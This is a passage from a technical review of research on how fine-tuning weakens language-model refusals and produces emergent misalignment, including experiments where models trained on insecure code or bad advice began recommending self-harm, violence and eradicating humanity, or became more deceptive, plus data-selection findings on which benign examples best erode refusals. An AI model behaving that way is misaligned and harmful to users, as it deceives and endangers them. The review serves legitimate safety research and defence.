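The second estimate becomes tiny as the model learns to refuse and large as it stops refusing. The 100 harmful requests also came from the data used for the extra safety training, so the trained model should have fitted their refusals closely. A rise in measured sharpness may therefore result from lost refusals rather than cause them. That explanation doesn't account for why sharpness fell in the middle layers and rose in the last one, so where it changed may still be informative.

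### How training can bend towards a sensitive direction

Unrelated training can affect refusals, which is surprising if they depend on only a few directions. In a space with n dimensions, a random update has on average a fraction d/n of its squared length in any given d directions. With a million sensitive directions in a model of 8 billion weights, that would be 0.0125%. Real updates aren't random, however. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an update that starts at right angles to the sensitive directions can bend towards them as training continues.

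The bending comes from the curvature of the new task's loss. Let g be the gradient of that loss at the start of training, and let H be its Hessian, a table of how each slope changes as each weight moves. Let t be training time, meaning the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. If the steps are very small, the weights move by

θ(t) − θ₀ = −t g + (t²/2) H g + terms of order t³

The first term describes a straight line along the initial gradient g. The second term describes how the path curves away from that line, and it can point in a sensitive direction even if g doesn't.

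Springer and colleagues use a number γ for the strength of the bend towards the sensitive directions, counting movement more heavily where the Fisher information is larger. If the initial gradient has no component in those directions, the weighted movement along them is at least about γt²/2. The damage is half the square of this movement, so

damage ≥ ½ × (γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8

In their fourth-power law, the movement grows with the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of the movement. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the bound on the damage by 2⁴, or 16.

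A model with two weights, a and b, both starting at 0, illustrates the mechanism. Refusals depend only on b, which has a Fisher value of 1, and the loss for the new task is −a − ab. The slope of this loss with respect to b is −a, which is 0 at the start, so the first gradient step changes only a. Once a is positive, raising b also lowers the loss, so training begins to change b.

| Training time | a | b | Damage to refusals |
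|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.0050 | 0.0000125 |
| 0.2 | 0.201 | 0.0201 | 0.000201 |
| 0.4 | 0.411 | 0.0811 | 0.00329 |

Each doubling of the time multiplies the damage by slightly more than 16. Engineers who examined only the first gradient would wrongly conclude that the update couldn't affect refusals.

### What the fourth-power law assumes

Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable", but only under demanding conditions. They assume that the original model matches the desired safe behaviour exactly, though an appendix replaces this with a weaker local assumption. They also assume smooth training in infinitely small steps. Real training uses larger steps on random batches, often with a different step size for each weight, as in AdamW.

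The initial gradient must also be almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions. If a weighted component of size ε remains, the bound on the movement becomes γt²/2 − εt, which is uninformative until t exceeds 2ε/γ. If the component is large, the damage grows with t² from the start, which is worse early on because t² is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The sensitive directions can also rotate during training, in which case the law holds only if the bend is strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

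The proof also has a gap. The quadratic formula for damage leaves an error proportional to the cube of the whole update's length. Most of the update lies outside the sensitive directions, and its length grows in proportion to t, so the error can be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. If γ and the constant in the error are both 1, the bound at t = 0.1 is 0.0000125, but the error could be 0.001, which is 80 times as large. The two-weight model avoids this problem because the weight a has no effect on refusals. For a real model, the proof would also have to assume that movement outside the sensitive directions does very little damage.

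Even a complete proof would give a lower limit on KL divergence, not on unsafe answers, and KL divergence also rises if a model becomes more cautious. The attack success rate can't keep following a fourth power, because it can't exceed 100%. In Guo and colleagues' Llama model with 256 extra safety examples, the rate was 85.7% after 100 harmless examples and 74.8% after 5,000.

### How far experiments have tested it

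Springer and colleagues tested two parts of their theory on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion. They first estimated the Fisher information from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions accounted for most of it. Some concentration was inevitable, because 100 gradients can span at most 100 directions. The steep decline in Fisher information within those directions is better evidence. So is Guo and colleagues' finding that safety was more concentrated than science when they used 100 examples for each.

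They then trained the models on several datasets and rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful). The table shows the results for three ordinary datasets and one made up of harmful answers.

| Training data | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, all weights | Llama, LoRA | Llama, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
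| 100 Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 school maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

The paper reports that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but two of the Llama runs with LoRA scored 1.10 for harmfulness, compared with 1.11 before training. The size of the effect depended on the model as much as on the data. Training on the same kind of maths problems made Qwen much more harmful but left Llama almost unchanged.

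To connect these results to the geometry, Springer and colleagues calculated an overlap score from each change in the weights, ΔW:

overlap score = ΔWᵀ F ΔW

The score is twice the usual estimate of the KL divergence, calculated after compressing each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers. With full fine-tuning, it was clearly higher for harmful answers and bad advice than for ordinary data. It did not single out a set of Alpaca examples chosen to weaken safety, and it showed no clear relation to harmfulness under LoRA. The score also depends on both the direction and the size of the weight changes, so doubling every change quadruples it.

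Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to predict risk without a set of harmful test requests, but engineers can calculate it only after at least some training because it depends on the weight changes. The score also doesn't test the fourth-power law. Testing that would require measuring damage at several early points in the same run and checking whether doubling the training time multiplied the damage by about 16. They didn't measure the bend because doing so takes too much computation for models of this size. The experiments support the idea that sensitive directions matter, but they don't show whether training bends towards those directions or overlaps with them from the start.

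### Whether safety has its own directions

In both geometric accounts, refusals depend on a few directions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They searched five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters for a subspace (a set of directions and all their combinations) that affected safety without affecting usefulness, and found none.

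The researchers took their candidate directions from earlier weight changes. They subtracted the weights of a base model from those of its aligned version, which had been through safety and instruction training. They then used singular value decomposition to find the directions that accounted for most of the change. They did the same for models trained only on safe answers.

If the main directions were safety directions, a harmful update should lie in them more than a useful one does. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this by training the aligned models separately on mathematics and on harmful answers. Both updates had about the same share of their squared length in the main directions, and that share was no greater than in random directions. The main directions did influence behaviour more than random ones, but on both tasks. Keeping only the part of an update that lay in the main directions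 preserved more mathematical skill, and more harmfulness, than keeping only the part in random directions.

In a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, keeping the main directions instead of random ones made more difference to harmfulness than to mathematics. Harmful training raised the harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41, and keeping half of the directions gave 2.61 with the main ones and at most 2.15 with random ones. Mathematics training raised accuracy from 20% to 30%, and keeping half of the directions gave 26% with the main ones and 25% with random ones. In the other models, this contrast between harmfulness and mathematics was smaller or absent.

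A second experiment tested whether engineers could remove the harmful part of an update. Training a small Qwen model on a mix of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers raised its mathematics accuracy from 47% to 60% and its harmfulness score from 1.55 to 2.16. Removing the candidate directions from the update lowered both. It reduced mathematical skill more sharply than removing random directions did, but reduced harmfulness at a similar rate. Because the training data included harmful answers, this experiment doesn't directly test benign fine-tuning.

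Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the updates with each other. They took the main directions of two updates, in matrices Q₁ and Q₂ with k₁ and k₂ columns, and calculated

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap is 0 if the two sets of directions are at right angles and 1 if one set contains the other. If there were a safety subspace, harmful training should overlap most with alignment, since they push safety in opposite directions. But in the aligned models, harmful training overlapped most with mathematics training. In the models trained only on safe answers, safety training also overlapped most with mathematics. All the overlaps were greater than chance.

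### Two different kinds of direction

Guo et al. and Springer et al. look for directions in which a small change to the weights would strongly affect safe outputs, while Ponkshe et al. look for directions in which earlier training moved the weights furthest. These directions can differ because a large movement can have little effect.

Suppose safety training moved one weight by 3 and another by 1, but refusals depend only on the second. The main direction of past change is then (3,1), which lies mostly along the first weight. If later training changes the weights by (0,−1), removing the part along (3,1) leaves (0.3,−0.9), so 90% of the harmful change to the second weight remains. Fisher information would have identified the second weight exactly.

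So refusals may still have sensitive directions, even though past weight changes showed no safety subspace. But neither Fisher study shows that those directions affect only safety. Guo and colleagues found that safety was more concentrated than science, but they didn't measure the angle between the two sets of directions. A few directions could be essential for refusals and also important for mathematics. All three sets of measurements would then be right, and engineers still couldn't protect refusals by blocking changes along those directions without also hindering some useful learning.

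The overlaps also matter for the fourth-power law. If mathematics training and safety training share directions, some harmless updates may affect refusals from the first step, without the run having to bend towards the sensitive directions. But the overlap is measured between whole training runs, so it could also come from a run that bent towards those directions along the way.

Similar caution applies to internal activity, where two groups of prompts can lie along the same direction and still be easy to tell apart. If every harmful prompt had the value +1 on some internal feature and every harmless one had −1, both groups would occupy the same line and their overlap would be 1, but the sign would separate them perfectly. Ponkshe and colleagues found that two sets of harmful prompts didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with mathematics prompts, which they take as evidence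 against a separate region for unsafe requests. This result is compatible with Guo and colleagues' claim that the models still recognize harm.

### Which examples do the damage

An older explanation is that particular training examples cause the damage. If the gradient of a harmless example points the same way as that of a harmful one, training on the harmless example should weaken refusals. Researchers call this gradient conflict because the example's update works against safety. The interference formula in the first section predicts the same effect. If this explanation is right, engineers could avoid the damage by removing the examples with the most conflict.

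Guo and colleagues tested this with two existing methods for ranking Alpaca examples, one by He and colleagues (2024) and the other by Guan and colleagues (2025). For each method, they trained the Llama models on the 100 examples with the least conflict and on 100 random ones. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Extra safety examples | Random examples | Least conflict, He's method | Least conflict, Guan's method |
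|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| 256 | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| About 10,000 | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

The low-conflict examples did less damage in five of the six comparisons, by up to 29 percentage points. But every model still answered more than half of the harmful requests unsafely. Guo and colleagues conclude in one place that these results rule out gradient conflict as the primary cause. In another they conclude that conflict affects how severe the damage is, which fits the figures better.

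Even the second conclusion is tentative, because the Alpaca examples with the least conflict may still have some. He and colleagues rank examples by how closely their gradients match those of harmful answers, not by their measured effect on refusals. The ranking also uses gradients from before training. If updates bend as Springer and colleagues propose, an example with no conflict at the start could develop some later. The results are consistent with this but don't test it.

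Choosing bad examples can make retraining more harmful. When Springer and colleagues trained all the weights of their Llama model on 100 Alpaca examples selected by He's method, harmfulness reached 3.70, compared with 1.76 for random examples. For their Qwen model, it reached 3.68, compared with 2.92. With LoRA, the selected examples were more harmful than random ones for Qwen but slightly less harmful for Llama (1.18 compared with 1.31). The examples had been selected for an older Llama model, so these results show that dangerous examples often carry over from one model to another.

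### Whether models revert to an earlier state

Another possibility is that benign fine-tuning undoes the most recent safety training and returns a model to its earlier behaviour. Guo and colleagues' released model resisted 44.8% of the harmful requests in the StrongReject benchmark. This rose to 90.5% after training on about 10,000 safety examples, then fell to 47.0% after further training on 100 harmless ones. On WildChat, which uses a different safety score, the corresponding figures were 16.0, 64.2 and 27.0.

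The main benchmark gave a different result. Attacks succeeded 6.2% of the time against the released Llama model, and 59.6% of the time against the model that had been given extra safety training and then retrained. Benign fine-tuning therefore did more than cancel the extra safety training. It may also have weakened the refusals that the model's developers built in before release. Comparing the retrained models with the original base models, which had no safety training, would help test this.

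A model can return to its earlier behaviour without its weights changing back the way they came. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful training shares fewer directions with alignment than with mathematics, the opposite of what we would expect if it simply reversed alignment. They studied training on harmful answers, so their result doesn't establish what harmless training does. The quick recovery after 10 safety examples also suggests that the retrained models kept much of what safety training had taught them.

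### Harmless questions that a model used to refuse

Harmless data can also train a model to stop refusing. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, studied harmless examples that a model initially tended to refuse. Training on the correct answers teaches the model to answer instead of refusing, and this can carry over to harmful requests that never appear in the data.

They compared this with training on ordinary harmless examples and on openly harmful ones. The table gives harmfulness scores from 1 to 5 on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

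| Model | Ordinary harmless examples | Harmless examples it tended to refuse | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen, 4 billion parameters | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

Two other benchmarks gave the same ranking. An automatic content filter flagged none of the examples in the middle column, so checking the text for harmful material would not have revealed the risk. The larger Llama model refused ordinary instructions about as often as before (3.5% of the time, compared with 3.0%), so the change was specific to requests it should have refused.

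Wang and colleagues found that teaching a model to answer harmless questions it had refused weakened its other refusals only if it began with a strong enough tendency to refuse those questions. The model also could not have a superficial way of telling the training questions apart from other requests, or it could learn a narrow exception and leave its other refusals mostly intact.

This is a concern for the pharmacy assistant if it initially refuses some pharmacists' questions. A poisoner could ask the same questions in the same words, so the assistant can't learn an exception for pharmacists alone. Before the update, the company could check how many of its training questions the old assistant refuses.

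Wang and colleagues found that training on ordinary data caused almost no loss of safety, while Guo and colleagues found that it raised the released model's attack success rate to 75.4%. Both groups used a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and examples from versions of Alpaca, but they used different harmful requests and scores, which may account for some of the gap.

The training method probably matters too. Wang and colleagues used LoRA in at least some of their experiments, while the 75.4% came from training all the weights. When Guo and colleagues instead used LoRA on 100 Alpaca examples, the same model's attack success rate was 2.4%, lower than before training, but it reached 44.8% with 5,000 examples.

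## How narrow training can change behaviour broadly

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that some language models trained to write insecure code then gave harmful answers to innocent questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. It differs from a loss of refusals, where a model answers harmful requests but still gives ordinary answers to ordinary questions. A fault in the step that turns recognized harm into a refusal can't explain emergent misalignment, because an innocent question gives the model nothing to refuse.

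### The insecure-code experiment

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that after GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained security flaws, its answers to unrelated questions included advice to electrocute oneself, suggestions to use violence to make money quickly, and arguments for eradicating humanity.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security course. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither control produced the effect. Since the second control used almost the same code as the original experiment, flawed code alone couldn't explain the result. The intentions implied by the answers seemed to matter.

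A second language model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the misalignment rate as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a preregistered set of 48. Betley and colleagues had picked the eight after seeing interesting answers to them, so 6% is the fairer estimate.

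### Replications on other models

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then tested whether the two versions differed significantly. The two versions of GPT-4o did. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and the largest Qwen3 model (235 billion parameters) showed a significant difference in both of two runs, while three others showed a significant difference in one.

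Training on reckless medical advice had a much more reliable effect, making all 12 open models in a second experiment more misaligned. Some of this effect may not be bad behaviour spreading to new subjects, because the test included questions about harm and human safety, which are close to the subject of the training data.

Domingues and colleagues tried to exclude such overlap. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, leaving out test questions on the subject of the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls hardly changed. They measured each behaviour as

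shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 60% to 76%, for example, is a shift of 0.4. The table averages the results over all 13 datasets.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Change in refusals (points) | Change in capability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3, 14 billion | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.3 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.306 | 0.446 | −4.1 | −1.7 |
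| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.236 | 0.408 | −2.8 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.220 | 0.587 | +2.5 | +1.3 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.217 | 0.583 | +3.8 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.197 | 0.334 | −1.6 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0 | +0.2 |

The two Gemma 3 models became considerably more misaligned while refusing slightly more often, which is good evidence that emergent misalignment isn't just a loss of refusals. Ministral's score is harder to interpret because the model also became less capable, so some of its worse answers may be mistakes rather than misalignment.

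Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible (a correlation of 0.67), while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with size. The two results are compatible because the correlation came mainly from models above 200 billion parameters and Domingues and colleagues tested none above 70 billion.

The original result with insecure code has replicated less reliably than the general phenomenon. In the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested, training on insecure code produced an average rate of 0.00 misaligned answers on Betley's eight questions, although it did make the models more discriminatory. Nadaf couldn't reproduce the contrast between ordinary insecure code and insecure code requested for a security course, which was supposed to be harmless. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the ordinary version gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers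 and the security-course version gave 4.5% to 8.0%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data.

### Why training may prefer a broad change

Suppose a score measures how bad a model's answer is. The score is 3g + m for medical questions and 3g for all others. The weight g acts on a general feature that is strongly active in every answer, and m acts on a feature specific to medicine. Both weights start at 0, and training on bad medical advice raises the score for medical questions to 1.

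Gradient descent changes g three times as fast as m, so it ends at g = 0.3 and m = 0.1. The number for medical questions is now 1, as intended, but for all other questions it has risen to 0.9. The narrow solution, g = 0 and m = 1, fits the training data equally well, but the weights would have to move about three times as far to reach it. Only examples of good answers in other subjects would rule out the broad solution.

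Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the two kinds of solution in real models. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found the general solution much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by changing only how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice, using two kinds of cosine schedule and three cyclic ones. They searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on other subjects. The differences they found were small and shrank as they added test questions, as we would expect from sampling noise. Changing the schedule alone didn't produce a narrow solution, but one may still exist, since they tried only one model, one dataset and one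 kind of intervention.

The broad change doesn't always appear at the same time as the narrow skill. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training on insecure code and looked for the last copy that was not significantly more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. On average, that copy had already learned 93% of the coding task. With medical advice, misalignment appeared after only 39% of the learning. The 93% figure may be too high, because a small change in behaviour can be present before it becomes statistically significant.

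One proposal is that the general feature represents the kind of person who would write a text. Consistently bad answers are evidence of a reckless or malicious author, and since the model uses the same representation on every subject, changing it affects answers on all of them. Nadaf tested this by measuring whether the first training step made misaligned answers to unrelated questions more likely. For the same code, the step had a stronger effect in 69% of 75 groups of questions when the prompts didn't present the code as educational. But the difference was only about 7% of the whole effect, so the implied intention had a minor influence on the first step. A step on ordinary, harmless conversation pushed the model towards misaligned answers more strongly than a step on the code with either kind of prompt.

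### Evidence for shared features

Nadaf found stronger evidence inside the model. He had the untrained Qwen model read the same answers twice, with an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless in one case and careful in the other. Since the answers were identical, any difference in internal activity came from the description. For each of four subjects, including code, he kept the four directions that accounted for most of the difference. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), the sets of directions for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions.

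Removing these directions from the model's activity throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model, without any training, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. The directions therefore influence broad behaviour. However, removing them also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn the narrow behaviour without becoming broadly misaligned. It also covers only one model.

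*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, most of them inactive on any given text. Fine-tuning shifted only 7% to 27% of the features. In every model studied, misaligned training strengthened features related to manipulation, sarcasm, role-play and attempts to bypass restrictions, and weakened features related to empathy, the assistant's identity and refusal. Emergent misalignment and lost refusals are different behaviours, but they may share some internal causes.

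In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against the idea of a single "misalignment direction" that engineers could find once and then monitor. An earlier paper had reported that models trained on different datasets developed very similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Li and colleagues found much the same for datasets in a similar format. In an Olmo model with 32 billion parameters, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77. But the similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04.

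The researchers then tried to repair the model trained on medical advice. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found with insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%. A safeguard built from one kind of bad data could therefore worsen the misalignment caused by another.

Nadaf's and Li's results don't necessarily conflict. Two directions can lie in the same plane and still be at right angles, so training on code and training on medical advice could move a model in different directions within the same subspace. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) supports this explanation. Across code, medical, financial and sports data, it found one substantial shared component and several weak ones, but most of each direction was specific to its dataset.

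### What predicts where the change spreads

If training changes a feature that many questions use, it should affect some questions more than others. Li and colleagues tested whether they could predict which ones before training. They recorded the original model's internal activity on the training prompts and averaged it. For each test question, they calculated

distance = 1 − cosine similarity between the question's activity and that average

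After training, the models gave more harmful answers to questions that were closer to the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models. The −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of individual answers, because Li and colleagues averaged questions in groups of up to 20 and chose the layer that gave the best result. In three of the four datasets, closer questions were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

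Distance did not help predict the effect of small changes in wording. Adding a few random tokens to a question could considerably change the average harmfulness of the answers, but the correlation between this change and distance was close to zero.

Zhang and colleagues also predicted behaviour from activity recorded before training. They fitted a linear model with 150 measurements per question and tested it on other questions, where it explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how well aligned the answers were after training. That is enough to help choose which questions to test.

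The format of the training data matters as well as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code. For example, a question about eligibility to donate blood became a request for a function, and the function returned the same wrong answer. They also rewrote statements of odd aesthetic preferences as code, and turned insecure code into advice. The code versions produced about half as much misalignment as the advice versions.

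*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) separated the subject of a question from the task. The researchers combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization), trained a model on bad answers for one combination, and tested it on all 12. Misalignment spread more readily to the same task on another subject than to a different task on the same subject. Training on bad medical advice, for instance, tended to affect financial advice more than it affected summaries of medical texts.

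To find out why training on some tasks changes behaviour more broadly than training on others, Askin and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on artificial sequences. Each task had two valid answers, such as the first and last items in a sequence. The researchers trained the network to give one answer in every domain, then trained it to give the other in a single domain. Neither answer was harmful, so the experiment tested only how far a change in behaviour spreads.

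The change spread further for tasks that the network had learned well. This relation was weaker but still present after allowing for how strongly each task changed in the domain used for training. Askin and colleagues suggest that the network uses the same computation for a well-learned task in every domain, so changing it in one domain changes it in all of them. For a poorly learned task, it may rely on separate rules for each domain. The study covered only six tasks, and a toy network may not resemble a large language model, but the explanation fits the general problem with shared weights, which let a network apply a skill to new subjects but also spread unwanted changes.

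### Misalignment from small updates

Freezing most of a network does not prevent these broad changes in behaviour. Domingues and colleagues trained only LoRA adapters, and so did Schreiber and Goldstein with their open models. Domingues and colleagues also cite earlier work that produced emergent misalignment with a single adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible rank.

A rank-1 adapter changes a weight matrix by baᵀ, where a and b are vectors. For an input x, the layer's output changes by

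(a · x) × b

The vector b is the same for every input, and only its strength varies. If adding b affects the tone and intent of every answer, even an adapter this small can change behaviour on every subject. Suppose a · x is 1 for medical questions and 0.9 for others. After training on bad medical advice, the adapter then adds 90% as much of b on other questions as on medical ones. The change would stay narrow only if a · x were close to zero outside medicine, and training on medical examples alone doesn't require that.

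Blocking the relevant directions in the weights may not work either. When Nadaf removed the directions associated with a reckless speaker from the gradients instead of from the model's activity, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the intervention. This may be because changes to other weights can produce the same internal activity.

The size of an adapter can still affect how far the change spreads. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. They tested it on ordinary photographs and on text alone. For each question, they rated three answers for misalignment from 0 to 100 and kept the worst.

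| LoRA rank | Questions about images | Text-only questions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 39.1 | 1.2 |
| 128 | 70.7 | 41.2 |

At rank 8, a text-only test would have missed the problem almost completely. Raising the rank to 256 brought the image score only to 71.4. With the paper's settings, a higher rank probably also let the weights move further, so the results don't separate the effect of training more weights from the effect of changing them more. The paper gives the same image score and margin of error, 39.12 ± 1.51, for a model trained on 10% harmful data, so one figure may be a mistake. Although the title refers to agents, the tests had models answer questions, not take actions.

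### When the change stays narrow

The strongest counterexample is Qwen3.8. Its misalignment rate rose only from 13.5% to 13.7%, even though Domingues and colleagues report that training converged normally. They suspect that LoRA had limited reach because it changed attention in only 16 of the 64 layers. The other 48 use a different mechanism, which the adapters didn't change. But the adapters did change the MLPs in all 64 layers, so much of the network was open to change. The model's capability, coherence and refusals also hardly changed. Either the model is unusually resistant or the update was too weak to affect it, and nobody has yet tested a stronger one.

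Gemma 4 is a partial exception. It changed little on seven of the eight behaviours but became substantially more deceptive, so a test that left out deception would have made the update look almost harmless. Domingues and colleagues used the same LoRA rank for every model, but the models' average shifts ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, so the share of weights left frozen doesn't determine how narrow the change in behaviour will be.

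Training all the weights can also produce a narrow change. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* reports that when the Qwen2.5 models studied were fully fine-tuned, training on insecure code affected only coding, while training on bad medical advice also affected behaviour outside medicine. Freezing weights is therefore not enough to keep a change narrow, and it is not always necessary. Gradient routing is designed to control which weights store a new behaviour, but it would also have to keep that behaviour from using a general feature.

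For the pharmacy assistant, the quality of the training answers probably matters more than the number of weights updated. The benign controls suggest that correct answers carry little risk of causing broad misalignment, although they could still weaken refusals. Outdated doses or careless replies copied from old records are more worrying because they resemble the bad medical advice that caused broad misalignment most reliably. Filtering answers by popularity isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers from a public question site and found some broad misalignment even with the most upvoted answers, though the most downvoted ones caused more.

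A tumour classifier has no persona to change, but the experiment with artificial sequences suggests it could have a similar problem. If doctors revised their definition of a tumour for lung scans only, retraining on those scans could also change how the classifier labels liver scans. This would be more likely the better the classifier had learned a single general notion of a tumour.

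## Protecting safety during an update

A company that retrains its assistant can try to preserve its refusals of harmful requests by changing the training data, restricting how the weights move during training, or repairing the weights afterwards. Most of these defences reduce the loss of refusals but don't fully prevent it. Some developers have tested their defences mainly on harmful training data, but a company such as a pharmacy would train on harmless data, which poses a different problem.

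### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest defence is to add harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, to the new training data. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, give the loss that several methods of this kind share:

α × (loss on safety examples) + (1 − α) × (loss on the new task)

SafeTune mixes safety examples into the new training data. Lisa alternates between the two every few steps and penalizes large weight changes between switches. BackdoorAlign puts a secret phrase in the safety examples, and the model's provider later adds the same phrase to users' prompts to trigger refusals of harmful requests.

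Zhang and colleagues found that no single α suited every task, and that for some tasks the ranges of α that gave a good balance barely overlapped. They write that a larger α helps the new task and weakens safety. The formula implies the reverse, so they may have swapped the labels.

In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for professional subjects such as medicine and law, with and without safety examples in the data. Across seven models, the attack success rate was 69.8% with the ordinary adapters and 1.4% with those trained with safety examples.

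However, all seven were base models, which had learned to continue text but not to refuse requests. They had no refusals for the ordinary adapters to weaken, so the 69.8% doesn't measure damage from domain training. The comparison shows that a model can learn to refuse while it learns a subject, but not that safety examples would preserve the refusals an assistant already has.

The benefit can be much smaller for a model that already refuses harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on database queries for 20 passes through the data. The success rate of attacks on it rose from 1.5% to 45.0% with ordinary training and to 38.5% with SafeTune.

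If every safety example that mentions a lethal dose ends in a refusal, the pharmacy assistant may learn to refuse pharmacists as well. The company could include legitimate questions about lethal doses with helpful answers.

### Choosing which examples to train on

A company can also leave out the training examples that do the most damage. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, identify them by the size of their gradients:

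Gᵢ = ‖gradient of the loss on example i‖

For each batch, their method works as follows:

1. Compute the loss on every example and drop those more than one standard deviation from the average.
2. Compute Gᵢ for the examples that remain.
3. Train on the examples whose Gᵢ is closest to the median, up to a fifth of the original batch.

This takes about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training but needs no safety examples. To test the idea, Bach and colleagues trained two models on different sets of 3,000 examples from Dolly, the collection of everyday instructions. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

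| Training examples | Qwen, 7 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Largest gradients | 18.4 | 15.1 |
| Random | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| Gradients near the median | 5.8 | 4.9 |

They then trained models on general instructions, mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension, one after another. Averaged over the four stages, the Qwen model's attack success rate was 36.7% with all the data, 31.1% with a random fifth and 10.2% with their selection. For Llama, the rates were 44.2%, 31.9% and 18.3%. Choosing the smallest gradients lowered the rates further, to 8.4% for Qwen and 13.3% for Llama, but reduced performance on the new tasks by one or two points.

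Large steps alone don't explain the damage. When the researchers kept all the examples and capped the size of the gradient, the Qwen model's rate was still 31.2%. The examples with large gradients were mostly short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for those near the median. These models normally give long answers, so a very short one requires a large change. That could be a problem for the pharmacy assistant, because the filter might discard answers that give only a dose. Rewriting them in the assistant's usual style might help, but Bach and colleagues didn't test this.

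Filtering also can't be a complete solution, because ordinary examples cause harm too. In these experiments, random examples weakened refusals, and even the selected ones raised attack success above its original level. In the earlier Alpaca experiments, both random examples and those with the least gradient conflict destroyed most refusals. The Alpaca experiments trained all the weights and ranked examples by gradient direction, while Bach and colleagues used LoRA for their task sequences and ranked examples by gradient size. Their filter might do better under the harsher conditions of the Alpaca experiments, but the evidence so far suggests that choosing different examples can reduce the loss of safety without preventing it entirely.

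### Adjusting a penalty to the risk

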